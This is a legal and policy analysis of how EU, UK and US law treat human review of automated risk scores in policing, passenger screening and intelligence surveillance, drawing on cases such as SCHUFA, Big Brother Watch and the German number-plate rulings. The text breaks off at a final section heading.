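An agency can test how much difference its human reviewers make, but its legal duties depend on other questions. Under EU data protection law, the main question is whether a decision rests solely on automated processing. In the UK, it is whether a person was meaningfully involved. US federal agencies must establish whether an AI output was a principal basis for a decision. Duties under the EU's AI Act depend mostly on what the software is for.

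### Two data protection rules in the EU

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to face decisions "based solely on automated processing, including profiling" if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. Profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for example to predict their behaviour or movements. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented.

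The GDPR covers companies and most public bodies, including immigration offices that decide on visas and residence permits. It does not cover police and prosecutors when they deal with crime. They fall under the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, which each member state has to write into its own law. Article 11 of the directive also concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, but it differs from Article 22 in several ways:

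- A legal effect counts only if it is adverse. A decision without a legal effect still counts if it significantly affects the person.
- Only a law can authorise such a decision. Consent and contracts are no use to the police here.
- The authorising law must at least give the person a right to human intervention.
- Profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data, such as ethnicity or religion, is illegal even if a human makes the final decision.

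Neither law defines how much human involvement takes a decision outside the rule. The EU's data protection authorities partly addressed this in guidelines on the GDPR, adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. Under these guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A token gesture is not enough, so an officer who approves every alert without reading it would not count as sufficient human involvement, although the same officer would be in the loop by Baum and Laux's definition.

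Neither law covers national security, which the EU treaties reserve to the member states. Article 11 therefore does not apply to an intelligence service that scores people for its own purposes, and only national law and the European Convention on Human Rights limit what the service may do with the scores.

### Why a credit score was a decision

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. An agency could therefore have software calculate a score, ask an official to make the final decision, and argue that Article 22 does not apply. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) made this argument much harder to defend in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment.

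SCHUFA is a private German company that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and supplies the scores to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96%, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), and explained its method in broad terms. It refused to disclose the factors in the score or their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

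The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was already an automated decision. The judges went through the three conditions in Article 22:

1. *There must be a decision.* The GDPR does not define the word. The judges read it broadly, partly because the law's preamble states that a decision "may include a measure". They concluded that it can cover the result of calculating somebody's creditworthiness.
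2. *The decision must rest solely on automated processing.* Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the question from Wiesbaden already described the calculation as automated.
3. *The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect.* The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases if the score is too low. Lenders therefore "draw strongly" on the score, and it affects the applicant significantly.

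The CJEU concluded that calculating a credit score is itself a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the score plays a "determining role" in whether someone gets credit.

The judges supported this reading by arguing that, without it, companies could avoid the rule by splitting the process between them. People subject to an automated decision have a right to meaningful information about the logic behind it. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand this information from SCHUFA. She could ask the bank, but the bank generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

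Noguera (2024) points out in *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)* that a bank employee made the final decision, and that companies had until then assumed such a step kept them outside Article 22. Under the definition used here, the refusal of the loan was not an automated decision, because the employee could have changed it. The CJEU did not have to examine how carefully the employee had reviewed the application, because it treated the score as a separate, earlier decision in which no employee had taken part.

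Under the judgment, SCHUFA may still produce credit scores if one of the three exceptions applies and it provides the safeguards that go with that exception. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about whether German law provided a valid exception, because the relevant provision regulated the use of scores but not their calculation.

The judges gave no percentage at which a lender starts to draw "strongly" on a score, and their evidence concerned only applicants with low scores. A bank could refuse nearly all of those applicants and still turn down many people with good scores for other reasons, such as a low income. The closest police equivalent to the refusal rate for low scores is therefore the share of high-risk scores that lead to action against the person. An overall rate of agreement between officers and software would also count people the software cleared.

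Verfassungsblog welcomes the ruling but points out that whether a score is a decision depends on what somebody else later does with it, so the same score could count as a decision at one bank but not at another. This is a practical problem because the scoring company has to tell people about automated decisions before it knows how its customers will use the scores. One solution would be to treat every credit score as a decision. In the United States, credit agencies already have to give consumers their scores on request, along with the main factors that lowered them, whatever the scores are for.

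### Does the same reasoning apply to police scores?

The SCHUFA judgment concerned a private company and Article 22, so applying it to the police means extending it to another law.

The wording of Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive supports reading it as broadly as Article 22 of the GDPR. Both articles refer to decisions based solely on automated processing, and the two laws define profiling in the same way. The CJEU held that Article 22 is a prohibition, even though it looks like a right that people have to invoke. Article 11 is explicitly a prohibition, so it would be strange to read it more narrowly. According to Verfassungsblog, the ruling is likely to matter whenever one organisation, public or private, uses a score that another has produced.

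Police work can also be split in the way that worried the judges. A central unit or a vendor may calculate a score, and an officer at a local station then acts on it without knowing how it was produced. Like the bank, that officer cannot explain the result. At the Dutch police station, the patrol officers did not even know whether the advice on their slides came from software.

There are also good arguments against the extension. The CJEU stressed that the SCHUFA case involved three parties. When a police force both calculates a score and acts on it, it is responsible for both steps and cannot escape the rules by attributing the decision to someone else. The argument that a narrow reading would deprive suspects of information is also weaker, because the Law Enforcement Directive has no equivalent of the GDPR right to learn about the logic of an automated decision.

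The facts of policing may also differ from those of lending. Banks turned down almost everyone with a low score, whereas some PRECOBS operators rejected half of the alerts. The English force that ranks offenders attaches no fixed consequence to a high score. It is hard to compare being refused a loan with being put on a list when the only result may be that someone reads a file.

The case for extending the ruling is strongest where the score nearly settles what happens next. VioGén, the Spanish tool for domestic violence cases, is a good candidate because officers cannot reduce protection below the level the software sets. That level hardly has an adverse legal effect on the woman, but it significantly affects her because it determines how closely the police protect her. The arguments against extending the ruling are more convincing for a ranked list that officers use alongside their own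 knowledge.

If the judgment were extended to police scores, a member state could still authorise a scoring tool by law as long as it added safeguards, including a right to human intervention. The main effect would be to make parliaments debate such tools before the police relied on them.

### Judgments that require a human to review each hit

In two other cases, the CJEU required human review directly, without first asking whether a decision was solely automated.

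*La Quadrature du Net* (2020) concerned French rules that required telecoms companies to analyse their customers' traffic and location data automatically for signs of terrorism. The CJEU allowed this only while a country faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable, and only if a court or an independent body can review the order. Because automated analysis always involves some errors, a human must re-examine each positive result individually before the authorities take any measure against the person it flags, including collecting that person's data in real time.

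This judgment reaches further into intelligence work than the data protection laws do. The French government had argued that national security was its own responsibility. The judges replied that EU law applies when a state obliges companies to process data, even if the data is for an intelligence service. It does not apply if the service intercepts the data with its own equipment and places no obligation on a company, so the duty to review hits can depend on how the service obtains the data.

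*Ligue des droits humains* (2022) concerned the EU's system for screening passenger name records (PNR). The PNR Directive already required staff to review each hit by non-automated means, and it barred authorities from taking a decision with serious consequences for a passenger only because of the automated processing. The CJEU added detail to these duties:

- Member states must give reviewers clear and precise rules, and the passenger information units must set objective criteria for the review.
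- Staff must document the reviews so that others can check whether they were lawful.
- The screening rules must take account of facts that point away from an offence as well as facts that point towards one.
- Authorities that receive a hit must, where appropriate, prefer the result of the human review to the software's.

The judges justified the human review by writing that in 2018 and 2019, at least five out of six of the people whom the software had identified turned out to be wrong matches. This figure seems to come from the European Commission's percentages for hits and referrals, which support it only roughly. Reviewers dropped about 84% of hits in 2018, slightly more than five in six, but about 81% in 2019, slightly fewer. A dropped hit is also not always a wrong match. Under the directive, reviewers must check whether an authority needs to take action, and they may decide that it does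 not, even though the software identified the right person. Some of the hits that they pass on will also be wrong. The figure is best read as a measure of how often reviewers reject the software's hits.

The CJEU also held that the units may not use self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review, because the directive requires "pre-determined" criteria. Another reason was that a reviewer may be unable to find out why such a system flagged a passenger, which would make the review ineffective. For the same reason, passengers could struggle to challenge the result in court.

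The judges were interpreting a word in the PNR Directive, which does not apply to burglary forecasts or offender scores, so their ruling is not a general ban on machine learning. Even for passenger data, the wording seems to allow analysts to find a pattern with machine learning, examine it and write it down as a fixed rule. However, the concern about opacity would also apply to a model that never changes but is too complex for a reviewer to understand. Germany's 83 rules are clearly permitted if staff write and revise them, no matter how often.

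### The EU AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their purpose, so a human reviewer makes less difference to whether it applies.

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the Act has banned AI systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or an assessment of their personality traits and characteristics. The preamble gives nationality, place of birth, number of children, debt and type of car as examples of such characteristics. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

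In Article 22 of the GDPR, "solely" describes how a decision was made, so careful human review can take the decision outside the rule. The AI Act instead uses the word to describe what a risk assessment is based on. A police force that predicted crimes from people's debts and addresses could not avoid the ban simply by having an officer approve each prediction. The officer would need facts that already connected the person with a crime.

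The boundary is least clear for scores that use police records. A conviction is a verifiable fact, but it concerns an old offence, not the one the software predicts. On a strict reading, a score calculated from past offences is still profiling, while on a looser one the offences are objective facts that take the score outside the ban. The Act's list of high-risk systems gives the looser reading some support. It includes tools that assess the risk of reoffending "not solely" on the basis of profiling, as well as tools that assess past criminal behaviour, and the Act would not need to regulate such tools if it banned them all.

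The ban generally does not cover place-based forecasts, such as those from PRECOBS, because they do not assess a person. It could apply if a police force used a neighbourhood's risk to score the people who live there.

High-risk systems are legal but come with duties. The list of high-risk systems includes several law enforcement tools and tools that border authorities use to assess the risk a traveller poses. Some listed systems can be exempt from these duties if they do not materially influence decisions, for example because they only perform a narrow procedural task. A system that profiles people never qualifies for this exemption, so a police force using one cannot claim it by arguing that officers make up their own minds about each score.

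Article 14 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the agency using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act sets no minimum override rate, so an agency could meet the requirements on paper while its reviewers accepted every output.

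These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed making the start date conditional, but the Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the Parliament both preferred a fixed date of 2 December 2027 for systems on this list, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI*. The Council adopted the amending regulation on 29 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, and the later date now applies. Until then, a police score that the ban does not cover does not have to meet the Act's rules on human oversight, although Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive still applies.

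The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exemption depends on the purpose, whichever organisation uses the system. If an intelligence service and a police force use the same system, the service may be exempt while the police force is not. Because the use must be exclusive, the intelligence service would lose the exemption if it also used the system for ordinary criminal investigations.

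### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of changes to EU digital law called the Digital Omnibus, which included a new version of Article 22. The Commission wanted to make clear that automated decisions are allowed under certain conditions. It also wanted to loosen the exception for contracts, so that a company could rely on it even if a human could have made the same decision.

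The Council changed course on this several times:

- In February 2026, its first draft seemed to drop the new version of Article 22. The digital rights network behind EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed this.
- In April, an amendment to Article 22 was back. According to the Council of the EU's *Explanatory Note* (2026), it kept the structure of a prohibition with limited exceptions, and a recital, which explains a law but is not itself a binding rule, clarified the exception for contracts.
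- In May, a draft by the Council of the EU described Article 22 as a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions except under specific conditions.
- In June, the Council of the EU's *Presidency Note* (2026) listed both the amendment and the recital as unchanged.

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October and announced it in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). A detailed summary, Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, does not mention Article 22. The amendment may have been dropped, or it may only have been too small to include. The June draft is an unreliable guide to the October position because the Council reversed at least one other decision in between. In June, it had rejected a special article on using personal data for AI, but the version approved in October contains one, according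 to *AI*, a statement by noyb, a privacy group that opposes the article.

Article 22 was therefore still part of the negotiations in June, and its place in the October position is uncertain. The law has not changed. The Society for Computers & Law explains that the Parliament has to adopt its own position before negotiations on a final text can begin.

The proposal matters less to the police than to banks. It would loosen the exception for contracts, but a police force has no contract with the people it scores. The drafts from April to June also kept the word "solely", on which the SCHUFA judgment was based. The package does not amend the Law Enforcement Directive. A recital in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), the February draft, would postpone the necessary adaptations of that directive until after the GDPR changes.

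### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR's wording when it left the EU but changed it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new Article 22A of the UK GDPR, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The new rules on automated decisions came into force on 5 February 2026.

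The Act clarifies the test for whether a decision is automated and loosens the restrictions on decisions that meet it. Under the old law, significant automated decisions were illegal unless an exception applied. Now they are generally legal if the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity.

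For the police, the same Act put similar rules into the Data Protection Act 2018. The rules cover only decisions with an adverse legal effect or a similarly significant adverse effect. The police may withhold the safeguards for certain reasons, for example if telling a suspect about the decision would obstruct an investigation. If they do, they must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement, but the suspect may never learn of it.

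The intelligence services have a looser test. Their rule applies only to decisions based on *entirely* automated processing, meaning that no human has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision. An analyst with an approval button has that opportunity, even if they approve everything. An MI5 decision could therefore fall outside the rule because of a human check that would count as rubber-stamping in a police force. The services can also claim an exemption from the rule where national security requires it.

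This looser test can sometimes apply to police forces too. The Act lets a minister designate a police body to process data jointly with an intelligence service if this is necessary for national security, and the rules for the intelligence services then cover that work.

The Act does not spell out what makes human involvement meaningful. In guidance on AI written under the old law, the Information Commissioner's Office expected reviewers to play an active part, to have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and to weigh it alongside other factors instead of applying it routinely. These criteria still seem a sensible way to read the new test, but ministers can settle some cases differently. They can make regulations specifying whether human involvement counts as meaningful, subject to Parliament's approval.

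UK courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account but do not have to follow it, because it came after Brexit. A British lender or police force could argue that the new wording focuses on the person who takes the final decision, and that a score is only one of the things this person considers. The duty to consider the extent of profiling supports the opposite view, because it stops the lender or force from ignoring where the reviewer's information came from.

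### The United States

The United States has no general law against automated decisions. For federal agencies, the most important rule is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It classes AI as high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety.

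An AI use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. The wording also allows a decision to have several principal bases, so a risk score can still qualify if an officer relies equally on the score and an interview. The test is therefore broader than "solely" in the GDPR and, in this respect, closer to "draws strongly" in the SCHUFA judgment.

Agencies have to test high-impact AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it, train the people who operate it, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal where appropriate. They had a year to introduce these practices and must stop using any AI that does not comply, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

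The test's weak point is that each agency applies it to itself, as the Department of Homeland Security did when it decided that ELITE was not high-impact. A company in the EU must also decide for itself whether Article 22 applies, but a data protection authority or a court can overrule it. The memorandum gives individuals no right to sue over a wrong classification.

It also does not bind state and local police, who carry out most law enforcement in the country. It excludes AI that is part of a national security system, which includes systems for intelligence activities and military command. Border and immigration agencies have no blanket exemption, so their tools are usually subject to the test.

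The table compares the main rules.

| Rule | What triggers it | Can a human reviewer take a case outside it? | Intelligence services |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | A decision based solely on automated processing | Yes, unless the score itself counts as the decision | Not covered |
| EU judgments on passenger and telecoms data | A hit from automated analysis | No, the review is compulsory | Covered if companies have to process the data |
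| EU AI Act | The system's purpose and, for the ban, what the prediction rests on | Generally no | Not covered if the use is exclusively for national security |
| UK police rules | No meaningful human involvement | Yes, if the involvement is meaningful | Separate rules for entirely automated decisions |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | AI output as a principal basis | No | National security systems excluded |

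### One police score under four sets of rules

Suppose a police force uses software to score 40,000 people in its records for their risk of committing a violent offence in the next year. The software uses their age, address, associates and past arrests, and raises an alert for the 1,000 highest scores. An officer reviews each alert. If the officer accepts it, the police visit the person at home and monitor them for six months. Officers accept 800 of the 1,000 alerts.

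**EU data protection law.** Home visits and six months of monitoring probably affect a person significantly, so the dispute would be about whether the decision is "solely" automated. The 200 rejections suggest that officers do more than approve alerts, but the overall acceptance rate can hide differences between stations. If one station accepts 495 of its 500 alerts and another accepts 305 of 500, the overall rate is still 80%, but a lawyer could argue that the review at the first station is a formality.

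The lawyer could also use the SCHUFA judgment to argue that the score itself is the decision. An acceptance rate of 80% falls short of "almost all cases", though the CJEU set no minimum. It would help to know how often the police visit people without an alert. If they visit 200 of these 39,000 people, the chance of a visit is about 0.5% without an alert and 80% with one. That looks like a determining role for the score, unless officers would have chosen mostly the same people from their own knowledge. If the lawyer wins, the force needs a specific law that authorises the tool and gives people a right to human intervention.

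How often officers accept the software's alerts makes no difference under the EU AI Act. The Act's ban depends first on whether the score rests solely on profiling. If the software used only age, address and associates, the ban would very likely apply, and the officers' review would not change that because it starts from the score and not from facts about a crime. The use of past arrests makes the case harder, because an arrest is a recorded event but does not prove that the person committed an offence. If the ban does not apply, the tool is high-risk, and the force has until 2 December 2027 to meet the rules on human oversight.

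Under UK law, a court would have to examine how officers reached the 800 acceptances. Officers who open the files, have time to read them and can reject an alert without fear of blame are probably meaningfully involved. Officers who see only the score and have ten seconds to decide are probably not, even if they accept the same share of alerts. In that second case, the force would owe people the safeguards or, if it had a good reason to keep the monitoring secret, a proper reconsideration by an officer. If MI5 ran the same process, the rule on automated decisions that applies to MI5 would not cover it even at an acceptance rate of 100%, because its officers would have had the opportunity to reject each alert.

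**US rules.** If the force belongs to a city, the memorandum does not apply. If it is a federal agency, the tool is presumed to be high-impact because it assesses the risk posed by individuals for law enforcement. The agency could cite the 200 rejections to rebut this, but they show only that the score was not the sole basis for a visit. The score could still be a principal basis, since every visit in this group began with an alert. The agency itself would decide whether the tool is high-impact, and the people it visited could not challenge that decision under the memorandum.

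## What the degree of automation changes for oversight

Most rules on automated decisions treat a human reviewer as a safeguard against software. But governments defending mass surveillance often argue that people keep their privacy as long as only a machine has processed their data. An agency can therefore defend its surveillance by pointing to the same lack of human involvement that would count against it in a dispute over an automated decision.

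### Can a machine invade privacy?

In the newspaper article *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis*, Richard Posner (2005), then a US federal appeals judge, defended the Pentagon's collection of data on Americans. He wrote that machine processing "cannot, as such, invade privacy", because a computer is not a sentient being. In his view, computers protect privacy by sifting out most of the data before an intelligence officer can read it. The only valid reason he saw to stop officers from reading the rest was that they might use it to blackmail or intimidate political enemies. He thought this unlikely because American officials could not keep such a secret for long.

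A computer that screens messages determines whose messages an officer will read, even though it does less harm to the author of a message it discards than an officer who reads it would. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, argues that an eavesdropper's intelligence matters because it determines the quality of the information that gets flagged or kept. Posner was describing searches for names and phone numbers. Software that can follow a conversation can report much more of what a human listener would have noticed, whether or not it is sentient.

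The security technologist Bruce Schneier also rejects the idea that collecting data counts as surveillance only once a person sees it. His example in *Surveillance by Algorithm* is GCHQ, which collected millions of webcam images from innocent Yahoo users with help from the US National Security Agency. On Posner's view, collecting the images that nobody opened did not invade anyone's privacy.

### German rulings on number plates and police data

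In *Automatic number plate recognition II* (2018), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had to decide whether the police interfere with a driver's rights when a machine reads a number plate, finds no match and deletes the record. Hidden cameras in Bavaria recorded each plate with the place, time and direction of travel, and software compared the plate with a list for that operation. If there was no match, the software deleted the record at once. If there was one, an officer compared the photo with the database entry and deleted the record by hand if the camera had misread the plate.

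A man who drove between homes in Bavaria and Austria sued, and the courts gave three different answers:

- The Bavarian Higher Administrative Court held that a scan without a match did not interfere with his rights, but that the risk of a false match did.
- The Federal Administrative Court held that neither did. An officer who saw a false match looked at it only to correct the machine's mistake.
- The Constitutional Court held that the police interfere with the rights of every driver whose plate they scan, even if no officer ever sees it.

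The last answer was a change from 2008, when the Federal Constitutional Court saw no interference if the police compared the plates promptly and deleted them without further evaluation. Ten years later, the court reasoned that the police scan each car to find out whether they are looking for it or its owner. They therefore have a "specific interest" in every driver's data, even if they delete it afterwards. There would be no interference if equipment picked up data for purely technical reasons and deleted it without a trace, and the authorities had no interest in it.

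The Federal Constitutional Court also distinguished plate scanning from speed cameras, which monitor how people drive but record a plate only after a violation. A speed camera is just as automated as a plate scanner, so the ruling depended on whose data the police recorded and why, not on the level of automation.

The judges classed plate scanning as an interference of considerable weight, so the police may use it only to protect interests of at least considerable weight. They also found parts of the Bavarian law unconstitutional, partly because it did not require the police to document their grounds for each operation.

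In February 2023, the same court ruled on laws that allowed the police in Hesse, which used Palantir software, and Hamburg to analyse their existing data automatically. The judges treated the analysis as a further interference, even if the police had collected the data lawfully, because combining records can reveal things about a person that no single record contains. How serious the interference is depends on the data and the method, and the judges were especially wary of complex and self-learning systems. They struck down Hamburg's law and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to rewrite its own. Under this judgment, more powerful analysis can be more intrusive, which conflicts with Posner's view that intrusion decreases as machines do more of the work.

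### Negligible for one person, but not for a crowd?

In 2020, the English Court of Appeal took a view much closer to Posner's. Ed Bridges had complained about South Wales Police's live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. According to *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI* (Janjeva, Calder and Oswald, 2023), the court judged the effect on Bridges to be negligible. The court added that a negligible effect does not become weightier because other people experience it too. Bridges still won on other grounds, mainly because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras.

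The judges had a procedural reason for not multiplying the effect on one person by the number of people scanned, since Bridges had complained only about the effect on himself. But if every case proceeds like this, courts will treat scanning 500,000 people as no more serious than scanning 50. Critics reply that scanning puts whole crowds under surveillance, which can be disproportionate even if each person barely notices. The UK's Investigatory Powers Act comes closer to the critics' view. It has special rules for intelligence datasets that mostly cover people of no interest to the agencies, partly because those datasets include so many innocent people.

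Before automation, the cost of staff also limited how many people an agency could watch. 200 analysts who each read 50 files a day can read only 10,000 a day, however many the agency collects. Computer Weekly's *AI in national security raises proportionality and privacy concerns* reports that AI could allow investigations to cover far more people than was ever possible. Even if automated analysis is less intrusive for each person than analysis by a human, an agency can use it on so many more people that the total intrusion grows.

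### An interference that grows by stages

The European Court of Human Rights, in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), had to deal with both machine and human processing in one system. The case concerned British intelligence services that intercepted international communications in bulk. The government accepted that this interfered with privacy, but argued that the only meaningful interference came when somebody selected a communication for examination. The judges instead described a gradual process with four stages:

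1. The service intercepts communications and stores them for a time, discarding some immediately.
2. Mostly automated searches pick out communications by means of selectors, such as an email address, or more complex queries.
3. An analyst examines the selected material for the first time.
4. The service keeps the results, uses them in reports and may share them with other countries.

The right to privacy applies at every stage. Intercepting communications and immediately discarding them is not a particularly significant interference, but the interference grows at later stages, and the need for safeguards is greatest when an analyst examines a person's communications. The judges therefore agreed with the government that human examination matters a great deal, but rejected its view that the earlier stages hardly matter. They also held that storing the data in a code that only computers can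 read makes no difference.

The UK lost the case partly because a minister had authorised the interception when an independent body should have. The Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021) criticises the judgment because access to the data no longer counts as "a separate and further interference". The German court, by contrast, treated collecting number plates and comparing them as two interferences. A service must justify each separate interference, and may find it easier to defend one long process as a whole. But the European judges reduced this difference by requiring an assessment of necessity and proportionality at each stage.

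### Judging new analysis of old data

A warrant usually covers the collection of data, but new software may later reveal much more from the same data. RUSI, a British defence think tank, raised this problem in its 2020 report *Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security*, which recommended that agencies reassess the intrusion whenever they apply AI to data they already hold. GCHQ has a partial check, because its analysts must write down why each query of bulk data is necessary and proportionate. The UK's surveillance inspectors found these statements detailed enough. However, this check relies on an analyst starting a search. A program that runs all day needs a different check, such as a review each time somebody changes its settings.

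Janjeva and colleagues interviewed 14 people, mostly from government and law enforcement, and found no agreement on whether machines intrude less than people do. One government lawyer thought it important that no human is aware of the data in the early stages. A police lawyer was more cautious and said agencies should first make sure they don't let a computer do anything they would not let a human do, and only then ask whether the computer is less intrusive.

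Both studies also raise concerns about systems that feed one another. One program might flag a bank transfer, a second might add the person's travel, and a third might rank the result. An official could assess each program separately and find all three acceptable, even though nobody had assessed the profile they produce together. Janjeva and colleagues suggest that agencies count their automated systems each year, measure how much data they process and map how they connect.

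Public opinion offers limited guidance. *UK Public Attitudes to National Security Data Processing* (Powell, Oswald and Janjeva, 2025) surveyed more than 3,000 British adults and found strong overall support for such processing. But Computer Weekly notes that the same research found people know little about what the agencies do, so respondents may have supported something they had little reason to think about.

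### When human review protects privacy and when it reduces it

In the traveller-screening example, officials who review every hit read the bookings of about 5,000 innocent people. If they instead searched everyone on the list without this review, they would open the bags of all those people.

Suppose a reviewer correctly rejects 4,000 of the false hits. Those travellers lose a little privacy to the reviewer but avoid a search, which most of them would probably prefer. The result is worst when the reviewer reads every booking and then approves every hit, because one official reads the booking and another still searches the bag. Human review therefore protects privacy only if it prevents enough searches to make up for the additional reading.

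This also explains why leaving humans out can protect people early in a process and endanger them later. An officer has little reason to look at the plates of thousands of drivers who match nothing on a list. But once the police are about to stop somebody, a careful look at the file intrudes little on them compared with the stop itself. Looking for the couriers the software missed, however, means reading the bookings of many more innocent travellers.

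### Who answers for a mistake?

The person nearest to a failure often gets the blame for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A human operator with limited control over an automated system can absorb the blame and protect the technology and the organisation behind it, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

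One of Elish's examples is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots made errors that stalled the plane. But automation had left them with little practice in flying by hand at high altitude, and they had to take over in an emergency.

Spanish police officers who use VioGén could be in a similar position. In each of the 55 killings where the software had rated the risk negligible or low, an inquiry could blame an officer for not raising the level. An inquiry that stopped there would not establish whether the questionnaire missed important signs or whether the station had enough staff. Some of those officers may still have ignored an obvious threat, and an inquiry should not excuse them just because they used software.

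In the reverse case, officials use the software to avoid responsibility. After ICE managers removed the tool's option to recommend release in June 2017, an officer who detained somebody could truthfully say that the tool had recommended it, and the managers that an officer had made each decision. Both could avoid answering for a policy that kept more people in detention.

If people and software make a decision jointly, as Amoore and Raley argue, it may be impossible to single out one decision-maker. Someone detained for a month by mistake still needs a person or an organisation with the power to correct the error and pay compensation, and software cannot do either.

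It would be fairer to hold people responsible for what they could have changed. Suppose a reviewer has to handle 1,000 alerts in a seven-hour shift, about 25 seconds each, and misses a contradiction on page ten of a file. Whoever set the workload is mainly at fault. If the reviewer had 20 minutes and the contradiction was on the first page, the reviewer is mainly at fault. In both cases, a developer who miscoded the data would be responsible for the original error.

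Private companies complicate oversight further. In *Automating security infrastructures*, O'Grady (2021) studied New York's public Wi-Fi kiosks, which also display emergency warnings. Automation gave the companies behind them discretion over when and how to use the kiosks in an emergency. The kiosks do not predict anything, but a police force that buys a forecasting product can likewise let the vendor choose some of the product's settings.

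The main objection to dividing responsibility is that everyone can blame someone else. An agency could prevent this by accepting full liability to the people affected and dividing it internally afterwards.

### What a defendant or inspector needs to see

When police stop a driver because of a tip and record only a speeding offence, a court can check the driver's speed but not the prediction behind the tip. To examine the whole decision, a reviewer would need the records in this table.

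| Record | What it helps to check |
|---|---|
| The score and the data behind it | Whether the software used a wrong or outdated fact |
| The threshold and software version that day | Whether the person only just qualified, or qualified because somebody had changed the settings |
| What the reviewer could see, and for how long | Whether the reviewer had a chance to notice a mistake |
| The reviewer's reasons | Whether the reviewer considered anything besides the score |
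| The rejected alerts | How often reviewers disagree with the software, and about whom |

A defendant mainly needs the first four for their own case. The rejected alerts concern other people, so an inspector can use them more easily than a defendant can, and may badly misjudge the tool without them. Suppose software screens drivers from two equally large groups, and an officer reviews each alert before a stop.

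| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 900 | 300 |
| Rejected by officers | 800 | 200 |
| Drivers stopped | 100 | 100 |

The software flagged group A three times as often as group B, but the officers rejected enough alerts to remove the difference. Somebody who saw only the stops would conclude that the system treated both groups alike and see no reason to investigate. If the officers became too busy to check the alerts and approved them all, the police would stop 900 drivers from group A and 300 from group B. Even with the alert counts, the inspector would need to know which alerts were correct, because the officers might have been wrong to reject so many.

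Courts have begun to require some of these records. Under the judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, intelligence services must keep detailed records at every stage of bulk interception. Before searching for an identifiable person, for example by email address, they must record a justification and have someone else in the service verify it. The body that authorises the interception must at least know which categories of search terms (selectors) the service will use, but it does not have to approve each one in advance, because there are too many and they change too often.

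Janjeva and colleagues suggest that an inspector could also ask when a human first looks at the results, whether that person can understand them, whether one automated filter passes its output to another system before anybody looks, and whether there is a limit on how much the reviewers can handle. An agency that cannot answer the last question does not know whether its review is feasible.

Agencies object that disclosure would help criminals avoid detection. This is a reasonable concern about thresholds and search terms, but it does not justify withholding them from a security-cleared inspector. In intelligence cases, an inspector may be the only outsider who can check them. Under the British law at issue in the *Big Brother Watch* case, intercepted material generally could not play any part in legal proceedings, so a defendant could not challenge it in court.

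The European judges accepted that intelligence services may not be able to tell people about bulk interception. They held that people could instead complain to an independent body that makes binding decisions, without having to prove that anyone had intercepted their messages. This remedy is useful to a journalist or campaigner who suspects surveillance, but less so to a driver whom the police stop because of a prediction. If the driver thinks the stop was for speeding, they have no reason to complain about a prediction.

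Keeping records can also conflict with privacy. When a Bavarian camera misreads a plate, the officer deletes the whole record. This protects the driver, but an inspector cannot later work out how often the cameras make mistakes unless somebody has counted the deletions. The police could count false matches for each camera without keeping the plates. For person-based scores, a count would not show whether reviewers treat similar people alike. To check that, an agency would have to keep some details of people it had decided to leave alone.

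### Does requiring human oversight make things worse?

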